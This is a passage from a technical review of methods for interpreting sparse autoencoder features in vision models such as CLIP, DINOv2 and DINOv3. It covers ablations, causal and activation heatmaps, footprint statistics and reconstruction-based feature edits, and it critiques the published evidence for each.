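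### What a changed prediction confirms

The bird results show that certain directions in CLIP's activations affect the classifier's predictions. They are weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. Suppose the classifier's scores for a photograph are 10 for blue jay, 8 for Clark's nutcracker, and under 7 for every other species. Suppressing any feature that adds 3 to the blue jay's score and nothing to the others will produce the reported change from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, whether the feature represents blue feathers, a crest, or blue jays as a whole.

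The new species' lack of blue is some evidence that the feature represents blue feathers. But similar species often differ in exactly the marking that a birdwatcher would name, so the classifier's second choice may have lacked blue whatever the feature represented. To make the test stricter, we could name the expected species before the intervention and compare the effect with that of suppressing other active features. We could also check that suppressing "blue feathers" makes the classifier worse at recognising other blue birds but not yellow ones. Stevens and colleagues report individual examples but no success rate over many images or features, so it is hard to know how often such a prediction would be correct.

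Suppressing the feature also does not show whether blue feathers make it fire. Recolouring the feathers in a photograph would test this. *Module saev*, the software's documentation, lists building datasets to test a proposed pattern as a separate step for the user to do.

A feature can also pass the test on images and have almost no effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* ran both kinds of test on the same eight features, using the 50 patches that activated each one most. Each feature had a recognisable main theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, though none was completely consistent. The classification margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

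| Change | Average fall in margin | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3 × 3 block around the top position | 4.91 | 22% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.11 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.11 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all 49 positions | 0.001 | 0% |

The regions were clearly important to the classifier, but no single feature was. This is probably because blurring landing gear removes all the information in that part of the picture, while suppressing one feature leaves the others that respond to the same part. So a feature's name may still be right even if suppressing the feature does nothing. The random controls show that the small effect was specific to the chosen features, and the published bird examples would be stronger with the same kind of control.

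Other work supports treating the two questions separately. Xu and colleagues point out that a feature can't be assumed to steer a model towards a concept just because its activations suggest it is relevant to that concept. Joseph and colleagues found that most of the CLIP features they tested fell below their steering threshold.

Researchers can test an interpretation of an SAE feature with the same intervention whether it came from photographs or a synthetic image, because the feature's decoder direction is available either way. Stevens and colleagues criticise synthetic visualisations for offering no way to check that the pictured pattern affects the model's behaviour. That criticism is fair for older work on neurons, but it doesn't apply once an SAE has been trained.

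### PatchSAE: from statistics to masks

Lim and colleagues used several kinds of evidence in sequence to study their SAE, PatchSAE. The statistics helped them choose which features to examine. Besides the cluster of rare, weak features, they found a second large group that fired often and strongly. More of the features in this group were interpretable, and label entropy gave a rough indication of how specific each one was. They acknowledge that the statistics don't guarantee that any particular feature is interpretable.

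The reference images then suggested a name for each feature, and the masks showed which part of each image the name should describe. For example, one feature fired on the printed word "MILK". Others, including those for "cake", "tooth" and "Christmas", fired on both the written word and a picture of the thing it named. Unlike a class-token activation, the mask at least narrows the response to the patches containing the letters.

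Lim and colleagues also used masks to compare two pictures of hens in different settings. A hen feature was active on the bird in both. Features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one picture, on the yellow areas and the netting respectively. Image-level activations would have listed the same features but would not have shown whether "yellow" belonged to the hen or the background.

They used the same method to compare layers, with separate SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and one patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The top features in layer 11 represented the bridge as an object, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top features in layer 2 fired mostly on the chosen patch alone and were harder to interpret. One photograph can't establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if deeper layers combine information from more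 of the image.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the features mattered for classification by replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and switching groups of features on or off. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% with its own activations, 64.82% with the full reconstruction, and 0.1% with every feature off, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They then ranked the features for each class by how many patches each feature fired on across that class's training images. Removing the top features for a class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

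This fits the weak effects of single features in the aircraft classifier, since a class may depend on a group of features that can partly replace one another. The opposite experiment, keeping only the top features for a class, is harder to interpret because the features are chosen using the correct class, which leaks information about the answer. Neither experiment tests whether any one feature in the group is named accurately.

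### Remapping after adaptation

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE to study how CLIP adapts to a new task. They adapted CLIP with MaPLe, which leaves its weights unchanged and uses a small number of labelled images to train a few tokens added to both the image and text encoders. Better accuracy afterwards could mean that the model now detects things it had missed, or that it connects what it already detected to the right class names.

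They ran the original and adapted models on 11 datasets, encoded both with the same SAE, and compared the most active features for each class. On nine of the datasets, fewer than 0.25 features per class became newly active on average. The table shows one of those nine datasets and the two exceptions, for the classes MaPLe was trained on.

| Dataset | Active in both models | Newly active | No longer active | Accuracy before and after |
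|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

On the flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the active features stayed almost the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from new connections between existing features and classes. MaPLe could make these connections just by changing the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for the class names. When the researchers kept the same number of top features in both models, the adapted model was still more accurate. On flower classes that MaPLe hadn't trained on, accuracy fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%, which also suggests that the model had learned particular classes rather than become better at recognising flowers in general.

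EuroSAT was the clearest exception. Some of its newly active features seemed specific to the classes, and some irrelevant features became inactive. Lim and colleagues leave open the possibility that adaptation improved what the model detects in satellite images.

Lim and colleagues' measure of activity may hide some changes in the other datasets. An image's score for a feature is the number of patches above 0.2, so if adaptation doubled a feature's activation on the same patches, the score would stay the same. They could then mistake stronger firing for remapping. An SAE trained on the original CLIP also has no features for directions that only the adapted model uses. To check for this, they trained another SAE on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet, and the experiments with groups of features gave consistent results. But adaptation raised accuracy on ImageNet by only about four points, from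 69.9% to 73.8%, so the check is less reassuring for satellite images, where new features seem most likely.

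## DINOv2's dictionary of 32,000 features: where a feature fires and what it depends on

Some features in DINOv2 fire on almost everything in a photograph except the object they depend on. People usually conclude that a feature responds to hens if its heatmap covers a hen, and these features show that this can be badly wrong. Fel and colleagues describe them in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The same dictionary has features that fire only on register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image, and three that fire throughout the dataset.

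### Eight active features per token

Fel and colleagues trained their SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet images, each of which the base-sized DINOv2 turns into 261 tokens. The SAE reproduces over 88% of the variance in these tokens. It uses BatchTopK, which keeps the $8n$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. A token therefore has eight active features on average, but a crowded patch may have more and a plain one fewer.

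To make the features depend less on the random starting point, Fel and colleagues used an "archetypal" SAE, in which each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$w_k = \sum_j s_{kj}\,c_j, \qquad s_{kj} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j s_{kj} = 1 .$$

The vectors $c_j$ are 128,000 cluster centres that summarise the training activations. The constraint keeps features away from directions that no real token comes near. It is less clear how much the constraint helps with reproducibility. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work that attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to how training starts and to the metric used to measure it.

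The average feature in this dictionary fires on 0.025% of tokens, or roughly 91,000 of the 365 million in the images. The table compares this average with four hypothetical features, assuming 1,400 images per class.

| Where the feature fires | Firing rate per token | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 patches in every rabbit image | 0.0008% | 1/33 |
| 200 patches in every rabbit image | 0.08% | 3 times |
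| The class token of every image | 0.38% | 15 times |
| The left half of every image | 49% | 2,000 times |

The first two features fire on exactly the same photographs, but one has a firing rate 100 times higher than the other because it covers a larger area.

### Finding the features that a classifier uses

Nobody can inspect 32,000 features carefully, so Fel and colleagues looked for the ones that mattered most to a task. They trained linear layers on DINOv2's activations for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. If $v_c$ is the vector of weights for class $c$, then feature $k$ contributes on average

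$$\phi_{k,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(w_k \cdot v_c) = r_k\, m_k\,(w_k \cdot v_c),$$

where $r_k$ is the firing rate and $m_k$ is the conditional mean activation. The product $w_k \cdot v_c$ measures how far the feature's decoder direction raises the score for the class.

This measure favours features that cover a large area. Suppose one feature has an activation of 5 on 20 patches of a rabbit, and another has an activation of 1 on 200 patches around it, for totals of 100 and 200. If both decoder directions align equally well with the rabbit class, the second feature contributes twice as much. The measure is accurate here, because DINOv2's classifier averages over the patches and so receives more from the second feature.

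For segmentation, the 50 most important features all fired along the borders of objects. For classification, the most important features usually included some that fired on the object or its parts. But for several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three also included a feature that fired everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features.

### Three kinds of evidence about one feature

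Photographs that activate the rabbit version of this feature show rabbits, but in the activation heatmap the grass is lit up and the rabbit is dark. Someone would therefore call the feature "rabbit" from the photographs alone, but "grass" or "background" from the heatmap alone.

To find out what the feature depends on, Fel and colleagues made causal heatmaps with a method called RISE. It covers random parts of the photograph, runs the result through the model and the SAE, and records the feature's activation. The value at pixel $i$ is the average activation over the masks $m$ that leave that pixel visible:

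$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,z_k(x \odot m)\;\big|\;m_i = 1\,\big].$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the masked photograph. Each heatmap took 8,000 runs of the model.

For example, suppose half the masks hide the whole rabbit and half show all of it, and the feature's activation is 6 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it isn't. A pixel on the rabbit gets a value of 6. A pixel on the grass gets 3, because the rabbit is visible in half of the masks that leave the grass uncovered. The grass gets this value even though it contributes nothing to the activation, so the contrast between regions matters more than the value in any one of them.

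In the published examples, the causal heatmap is brightest on the animal. Masking the animal removes the activation on the surrounding patches, so the feature isn't an ordinary background detector. The masks also cover random parts of the background, so masking alone doesn't explain the drop in activation.

However, the causal heatmap is also misleading on its own. It makes the feature look like a rabbit detector and doesn't show that the feature is inactive on the patches covering the rabbit.

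| Evidence | Likely label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | Rabbit | The feature doesn't fire on the rabbit's patches |
| Activation heatmap | Grass or background | The feature needs the rabbit |
| Causal heatmap | Rabbit | The feature fires around the rabbit |
| Firing rate and label entropy | A feature for the rabbit class | Everything about location |

The last row applies if the feature fires mainly on one class. Its firing rate might then be about three times the average, as in the earlier table, and wouldn't stand out in a dictionary of this size.

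### Does the feature mean "not the object, but the object exists"?

Fel and colleagues describe the feature's meaning as "not the object, but the object exists". This description fits both heatmaps, but so do several others.

The feature may respond to a particular combination, such as grass in a photograph that also contains a rabbit. Masking the rabbit would remove the activation in this case too. Pasting the rabbit onto a beach or a plain studio backdrop would test this, because an Elsewhere feature should fire on the sand or the backdrop. The feature may also depend on any animal or prominent object being present, not specifically a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit with a fox of the same size, rather than masking it, would test that.

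A more serious possibility is that the "not" comes from the SAE. Attention can spread a signal meaning "there is a rabbit in this image" to every patch, including the rabbit's own. Call this signal $g$, and let $f$ stand for fur and $b$ for grass, with all three perpendicular and of length one. The patches then contain:

- on the rabbit, $g + f$
- on the grass, $g + b$.

An SAE that has to use few features might learn one feature with direction $(g+f)/\sqrt{2}$ for the rabbit's patches, and separate features for $g$ and $b$. The first feature reconstructs the whole vector on the rabbit, so the $g$ feature doesn't need to fire there, but it does fire on the grass. Its heatmap would cover everything but the rabbit, although the model had put the same $g$ signal in every patch. The negation would then come from how the dictionary divides up the vectors, much as the double curve feature in InceptionV1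 seemed to depend on how Gorton trained the SAE.

Measuring the activation vectors directly would help distinguish these explanations. In the example, $(g+f)\cdot g$ and $(g+b)\cdot g$ are both 1, so the signal is equally strong on and off the rabbit. If DINOv2 itself represents "the rabbit is not here", the signal should be clearly lower on the rabbit's patches. The masking experiment can't distinguish the two cases, because removing the rabbit removes $g$ in both.

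Training another SAE would also help, but comparing the two SAEs' decoder directions wouldn't be enough. Li trained SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 features on DINOv2 and SigLIP from different random starting points, and matched their features by decoder direction. Li then removed each feature and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output. The two changes were close for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Matched features can also fire on different parts of an image. For example, a rabbit feature in one SAE might fire around the animal, while its match in another fires on every patch.

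Fel and colleagues also suggest that Elsewhere features could help the classifier recognise a partly hidden rabbit by spreading evidence about it over many patches. This is plausible, but the masking experiment shows that the feature stops firing when the whole rabbit is hidden, so it can't help then. Switching the feature off and measuring the classifier's accuracy on partly hidden rabbits would test the idea.

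The paper gives no count of Elsewhere features. It reports the pattern for a wide range of classes, while a blog post by Fel and colleagues describes a pair of features for each ImageNet class, one that fires on the object and one that fires around it. The paper's appendix, however, describes the evidence as observational and specific to this model, and the conclusions as conditional on the dictionary, the linear layers and the datasets. The examples show that an activation heatmap can highlight the wrong part of a photograph, but the claim that DINOv2 has learned a form of negation needs more evidence.

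### Heatmaps that move when the photograph shifts

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, April 2026) approached the same problem by scoring every feature in a dictionary to examine how much its heatmap changes when the patches stay the same but their surroundings change slightly. The paper mainly studied three versions of CLIP.

For each feature, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated it most and made two crops of each, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions in the grid differ, and so do the edges of the crops. They scaled each heatmap to sum to 1 and compared the two over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved times the distance it moves.

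If the model's grid has $G \times G$ patches, and $p_m$ and $p'_m$ are the two scaled heatmaps for image $m$, the Contextual Dependency Score is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_k = \frac{1}{5\,(G-1)\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}(p_m, p'_m).$$

Suppose a feature fires on a single patch of a 14 × 14 grid. If the activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5. The shared grid is 13 patches wide, with a diagonal of about 18.4, so this image contributes a score of 5 / 18.4, or about 0.27. If only half of the activation moves, the score is 0.14. Because the heatmaps are scaled, a feature whose activation halves on every patch gets a score of 0.

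Most features scored low, but the scores also had separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues placed a threshold between the low scores and these peaks, at 0.14, 0.20 or 0.13 depending on the model. In the three CLIP dictionaries, 29%, 15% and 32% of the features scored above the threshold.

The high-scoring features fired mainly on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Earlier research had found that these tend to appear in plain background areas, where they lose information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image. In the smallest CLIP model, the high-scoring features had an average combined activation of 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other patches. For low-scoring features, the figures were 10.4 and 31.5. So when a high-scoring feature fires on a patch of sky, the activation may reflect something about the whole image, and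 shifting the image slightly may move the activation to another patch.

Ro and colleagues then removed each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear layers on what remained. The table shows ImageNet classification accuracy and the segmentation overlap score (higher is better).

| Model and task | Original | High-scoring features removed | Low-scoring features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
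| CLIP-B/16, classification | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| CLIP-B/16, segmentation | 25.9% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, classification | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, segmentation | 24.9% | 24.0% | 15.5% |

The segmentation results fit the idea that low-scoring features hold local detail. The classification results are harder to interpret, since removing either group improved accuracy in the model with larger input images. The low-scoring group is also two to six times as large as the high-scoring one, so removing it is a bigger change whatever the features represent. A control that removed random groups of the same size would have made the comparison clearer.

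The approach applies to DINOv2 as well as CLIP. The same two groups appeared in DINOv2, and removing the low-scoring features lowered its segmentation score from 25.3% to 15.5%.

A high score is a good reason to distrust a heatmap, but a heatmap with a low score can still mislead. For example, an Elsewhere feature that fires on the grass around a rabbit should still fire on the same grass after a shift of one patch, because the rabbit is still in view. Its score would probably be close to zero, and Ro and colleagues would class it as local, although it depends on an animal in another part of the image. The score measures whether the heatmap is stable, which is only indirect evidence of where the feature gets its information. But it needs only ten crops per feature, compared with 8,000 masked images for each of the causal heatmaps in DINOv2. It would make sense to use the score to flag unstable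 features across the whole dictionary and keep masking for features that matter to a particular claim.

### Footprints and register-only features

To find features that favour particular positions or types of token, Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's "footprint", its average activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. Footprint entropy measures how evenly this activation is spread over the positions. It uses the same formula as label entropy, with token positions in place of classes:

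| Average activation spread evenly over | Footprint entropy |
|---|---|
| The class token only | 0 bits |
| The four register tokens | 2 bits |
| The left half of the grid | 7 bits |
| 220 patches around the centre | 7.8 bits |
| All 256 patches | 8 bits |

Most features had high entropy. The footprint is an average over many photographs, so a feature can have high entropy without covering most of each image. For example, a feature that fires on one eye per image will have high entropy if the eyes appear all over the grid. Entropy doesn't pick out Elsewhere features either. If photographers usually put the rabbit in the centre, the feature that fires around it might have an entropy of about 7.8 bits, close to the maximum for patches.

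The low-entropy features included some that favoured one side of the image and one that fired only on the class token. That feature fired in every image, and Fel and colleagues think it works as an identity tag for the token. Hundreds of other features fired only on register tokens. The example images for these features shared properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections from water, artistic style or wide-angle lens distortion.

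An activation heatmap over the image covers only the 256 patches, so a feature that fires only on the registers looks as though it never fires. Masking parts of the photograph and recording the activation on the registers could still produce a causal heatmap. But for a property like motion blur, that heatmap might be almost uniform, because covering any one area would leave plenty of blur elsewhere.

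A better test would change the property itself in an image. Fel and colleagues did something similar for the 100 features most important to depth estimation. They altered images in five ways, including blurring them, filtering out shadows and warping the geometry, and measured how each feature's activation changed. The features formed three main groups, sensitive to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, although many responded to more than one of these. The names of the register-only features are based on inspecting example images. It would be stronger evidence to add motion blur to a sharp photograph and check whether the supposed motion-blur feature starts to fire.

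### Frequent features and the triangular plot

Fel and colleagues also plotted how many times each feature fired against its conditional mean activation. Most points lie inside a triangle. Features that fire rarely range from weak to strong, while those that fire often are mostly weak. Two features with similar firing counts can therefore contribute very different amounts to the reconstruction.

This differs from what Lim and colleagues found in CLIP, where many rare features were weak and a second group fired both often and strongly. The training method may explain part of the difference. BatchTopK removes small activations, so a feature that would otherwise fire weakly on many tokens may not appear to fire on them. The two studies also used different models, and Lim and colleagues counted images instead of tokens, so the plots aren't directly comparable.

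Three features lie far outside the triangle. They fire across the entire dataset with fairly low activations and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. If the "left" feature fired on exactly the left half of every image, it would fire on 49% of tokens, about 2,000 times the average rate. At such a rate, a feature with low activations can still have a high average over all tokens. A feature that fires on 49% of tokens with a mean activation of 0.5 when it fires averages 0.245 over all tokens, compared with 0.0001 for one that fires on 0.001% of tokens with a mean of 10.

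Fel and colleagues also looked for positional information without using the SAE, by training linear classifiers to identify a token's position from its activation vector at each layer. The classifiers could recover the exact position up to layer 8, but their accuracy fell sharply after that. By the final layers, the positional information had shrunk to about two dimensions, which is consistent with features that indicate a rough direction instead of an exact patch.

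It also makes sense that left and right need separate features, because SAE activations can't be negative. Let $h$ be a token's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A single feature proportional to $h$ would be zero over the whole left half. Two features with activations $\max(0,-h)$ and $\max(0,h)$ and opposite decoder directions can represent the full range. Fel and colleagues found pairs of features with nearly opposite directions, including one pair for left and right and another for white and black shirts.

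### When a high firing rate is a fault

The positional features are convincing because their activations vary with the token's position, which we can measure independently. By contrast, a feature that fired with an activation of 2 on every token would add $2w_k$ to every reconstruction, which the SAE could also do by adding $2w_k$ to its offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$. Such a feature would take up a place in the dictionary without containing any information about the image, so it is reasonable to call it a fault of training.

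The feature for the class token is an intermediate case. It fires in every image, so it does little to distinguish one photograph from another. But it does distinguish the class token from the other tokens, which makes it useful for understanding how DINOv2 keeps track of them.

A feature can also fire often because it responds to several unrelated things. Its top images might show only one of them, so sampling images from every activation level, as Gorton did, would be more informative. If the activations do not follow position, token type or any visible property, and the feature is absent from a retrained SAE, a fault is the more likely explanation.

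A fixed limit on the firing rate can't make these distinctions. Gu and colleagues' limit of 0.1% of images would remove all three positional features and the class-token feature. It would also remove a register feature for motion blur if more than one photograph in 1,000 were blurred. The limit may be sensible for a study of specific objects, but it would leave out much of what Fel and colleagues found.

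### What the public demo shows for each feature

Fel and colleagues released their dictionary in an interactive demo, the Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025). According to its documentation, clicking on a feature shows real image patches that activate it strongly and a map of its activation over the patches. The class and register tokens appear below the map, so features that fire only on register tokens are visible too. The demo's data also include each feature's firing count, its activation energy and whether it is dead.

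Another tab shows which features tend to fire together, while the main display places features with similar decoder directions near one another. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two features fired together and how similar their directions were, so a feature's neighbours on the display may fire on quite different images.

According to the paper's appendix, the demo uses optimised images. Each one starts as a photograph that strongly activates the feature, and 1,024 optimisation steps then increase the activation, with MACO's constraint to keep the image close to natural ones. The result therefore isn't independent of the feature's top images. For an Elsewhere feature, the optimised image could contain a rabbit because the original photograph did.

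The documentation doesn't list causal heatmaps among the demo's displays. The displays it does list would show a visitor rabbits in the example images and activation on the grass, but the visitor would have to read the paper to learn that the activation depends on the rabbit.

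## Bird and car features: telling apart features that fire in the same places

A causal heatmap can show that a feature depends on a bird's breast, but not whether the feature responds to the spots there, their density or their colour, because covering the breast removes all three. Gu and colleagues try to separate such properties by changing one feature's activation and turning the altered vectors back into a picture.

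Features are hardest to tell apart when every image shows the same sort of thing. Gu and colleagues describe two features that have nearly identical top images but different effects when edited. Changing one adds or removes a pattern, while changing the other alters the pattern's density.

They trained separate SAEs for two encoders, Meta's DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2, on each of four datasets: ImageNet, two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB) and a collection of car photographs (Cars). This makes eight combinations of encoder and dataset. Each SAE has 16,384 features, with an average of 32 active per patch, and takes as input the 256 patch vectors that enter the encoder's last layer.

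### From a feature to an edited picture

The method, RecSAEI, works as follows.

1. Encode a photograph and record the feature's activation $z_{p,k}$ at every patch $p$.
2. Choose the patches to edit. These are the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation in the image, with a minimum of four.
3. Multiply the activation at those patches by a number $\gamma$, and add only the resulting change to the original patch vector $h_p$:

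$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k .$$

4. Run the edited vectors through the encoder's last layer, then through a decoder that turns patch vectors into an image.

Suppose the activation at one patch is 5. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts $5w_k$, which removes the feature. Setting it to 2 adds $5w_k$, and setting it to 4 adds $15w_k$. A patch where the feature is inactive stays the same for any $\gamma$, so the method can't introduce the feature there.

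For the second step, suppose the feature's activations in an image are 8, 6, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which total 20. The three strongest patches account for 18 of that, or 90%, but a fourth is included to meet the minimum. Restricting the change to these patches keeps weak activations elsewhere from altering the image, although attention in the last layer can still spread the change to other patches.

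One feature's top images all showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence, or a bird in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature's activation, the tail became whiter. Increasing another feature's activation in three photographs added green herbs to each. These are selected examples, but they show the kind of ambiguity the method can resolve.

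### What the decoder adds to the picture

A synthetic visualisation, optimised from noise, shows what activates a feature. RecSAEI starts from a photograph in which the feature already fires and moves along the decoder direction, so its picture shows what the feature contributes to the patch vectors. The two pictures could therefore differ even if both methods work.

Edited photographs are also easier to read, because most of the picture stays the same and a viewer only has to find the difference. But this depends on a second trained network, the image decoder. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, introduced this type of decoder. They freeze an encoder such as DINOv2 and train the decoder to reproduce the original image, using three measures of error:

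- the difference between pixel values
- the difference in how another network represents the two images
- how easily a further network can tell the reconstruction from a real image.

The last of these favours realistic detail, whether or not the patch vectors contain it. If white tails usually accompanied dark wings in the training photographs, the decoder might darken the wings when a feature whitens the tail. Gu and colleagues compare the edited picture with an unedited reconstruction, which removes the decoder's constant errors but not learned associations like this one. Visualisations that use a generative model have the same weakness.

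The decoder also loses detail. Gu and colleagues use a later version from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and choose the variant that receives only the encoder's last layer. For DINOv3, Singh and colleagues report a reconstruction score of 18.93 decibels for the standard last-layer method and 27.03 for a variant that adds up 23 layers. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 11% and 4.5% of the full brightness range. A feature for fine feather texture might therefore change the vectors in a way that isn't visible in the picture.

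Small edits could also fail to show in the image because of how the decoder was trained. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes how random noise is added to the vectors when training these decoders. This teaches a decoder to draw the same image despite small changes in its input, and an intervention on one feature may be such a change. An unchanged image is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

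The earlier paper *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* edits an encoder's feature space and finds that rotations control colour in the reconstructed images. A rotation moves different vectors in different directions, whereas RecSAEI moves them all along the same direction, so some colour changes may be hard to produce with a single SAE feature.

### Predicting which photograph activates a feature more

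To test whether the edited pictures help, Gu and colleagues adapted the two-image task from the experiments with people, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. They tested 1,000 features for each of the eight combinations, with five pairs per feature.

The pairs were deliberately difficult. The two photographs had to be more alike in the encoder's overall representation than 99% of random pairs, yet the feature's activation on one had to be less than 15% of its activation on the other. The judge therefore couldn't succeed just by choosing a photograph of a bird over one of a bridge.

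The table gives the accuracy with DINOv3. "Bottom images" are photographs with the lowest activations, and "edited pictures" are reconstructions with the feature reduced and increased.

| Evidence given to the judge | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
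| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding bottom images to the top images improved accuracy in all eight combinations, by an average of 5.0 points. Adding edited pictures to the top and bottom images improved it in seven of the eight, by an average of 1.0 point across all eight. Bottom images need no decoder or intervention, so they are the first thing to add to a gallery.

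The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where edited pictures lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when added to top images alone and by 0.7 when added to both. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss. Unfamiliar images are also an unlikely cause, since Singh and colleagues trained their main decoders on ImageNet. Perhaps the judge relied on changes in the pictures that had little to do with the feature.

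The gains on birds and cars are small, so they need careful interpretation. With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error for a single accuracy is about 1.2 points if the pairs are independent, and probably larger because five pairs share each feature. In two smaller runs on NABirds with DINOv3, each with 200 features, accuracy with top images was 70.6% and 63.4%, so accuracy depends heavily on which features are chosen. Edited pictures improved accuracy in both of those runs too, so the claim that they help on NABirds is fairly well supported, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

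The last comparison may not be entirely fair either. The published prompt for the full set mentions heatmaps, but the prompt for top and bottom images does not. If the judge saw heatmaps only with the full set, the heatmaps could account for some of the gain. In the paper's general description, heatmaps accompany the top images, so the prompts may differ only in wording. But heatmaps can affect the result. When Gu and colleagues replaced the coloured overlay with outlines around the active patches, accuracy with top images fell from 70.6% to 67.0%.

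### Why low-activating images help

Bottom images can show that an explanation is too broad, which top images alone can't do. If the top images show birds with pale tails and the bottom images show birds with dark tails, "bird" and "tail" become less plausible explanations.

This depends on the bottom images sharing something with the top ones. A photograph that doesn't activate the feature still shows a bird in NABirds, but in ImageNet it may show a lorry, which rules out very few explanations of the feature. The results fit this account: bottom images added between 3.9 and 6.9 points on the bird and car collections but only about 2 on ImageNet. Choosing bottom images that closely resemble the top ones might help more on ImageNet, although the benchmark didn't test this.

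Bottom images may also have an advantage because they give the judge examples in the same format as the test. The judge sees pairs of high and low photographs, then has to sort another pair. It could do this by visual similarity, without identifying the property that separates high from low.

Gu and colleagues checked for this by having the model write one sentence about each feature, then judging new pairs from the sentence alone. On 200 NABirds features, adding edited pictures to the top images raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.7%. When the model was also given bottom images to write from, adding edited pictures changed accuracy from 67.3% to 67.1%. When pairs were judged from the images themselves instead of the sentence, the same addition raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%.

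Gu and colleagues explain this by saying that a single sentence can't express everything the images show. That is plausible, but someone who wants to name a feature needs the sentence, and here the edited pictures didn't improve it beyond what bottom images had already done. An experiment with people would also be useful, because a model and a person may notice different things in an edited picture, so the gain may not carry over to people.

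### Whether the edit survives in the picture

If an edited picture contains more of what a feature represents, the feature should fire more strongly on it. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting each edited picture back through the encoder and the SAE, using values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 4. They then compared the feature's activation on the edited picture with its activation on an unedited reconstruction.

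The activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In 63.1% of cases, it rose consistently as $\gamma$ increased. The average rank correlation between edit strength and response was 0.71.

Many of the remaining 36% of features probably responded weakly or not at all, rather than in reverse order. If they had all responded in exactly the reverse order, and the other 64% or so in perfect order, the average correlation would have been about 0.28. Weak responses are what we would expect if the decoder loses fine detail. The last layer may also alter the edit before the decoder receives it, or the feature's encoder weights may not respond to its own decoder direction once that direction has been turned into pixels.

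This is a serious limitation for anyone interpreting a single feature, because a convincing picture may be one in which the feature didn't respond as intended. Researchers could use the same test to screen pictures, re-encoding each one and discarding it if the activation hasn't moved in the right direction. Gu and colleagues suggest using this kind of agreement when training future SAEs and decoders. They don't report whether the judge did better with the pictures that passed.

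A picture that raises a feature's activation may still misrepresent the feature. If a feature responds to white tails and the decoder makes the tail white but also spreads it, the activation will rise, but a viewer may decide that the feature represents a spread tail. Comparing activations on photographs of white and dark tails in the same pose would be a better test.

### Features that the benchmark leaves out

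The 1,000 features aren't a random sample of the dictionary. Gu and colleagues first removed dead features, dense features, and features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. The last rule would exclude "Elsewhere" features, which fire around an object rather than on it. Each remaining feature also had to produce five suitable pairs.

The paper gives two limits for dense features. The main text excludes features active on more than 0.1% of images, while the appendix defines dense features as those with an activation frequency above $10^{-2}$, or 1%. The appendix doesn't state whether this is a percentage of images or patches, but it lists the limit among statistics for patch SAEs, so it probably refers to patches.

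The difference is large. With 32 of 16,384 features active per patch, the average feature fires on about 0.2% of patches. A feature's rate per image can't be lower than its rate per patch, so even a feature with the average rate would exceed the 0.1% limit.

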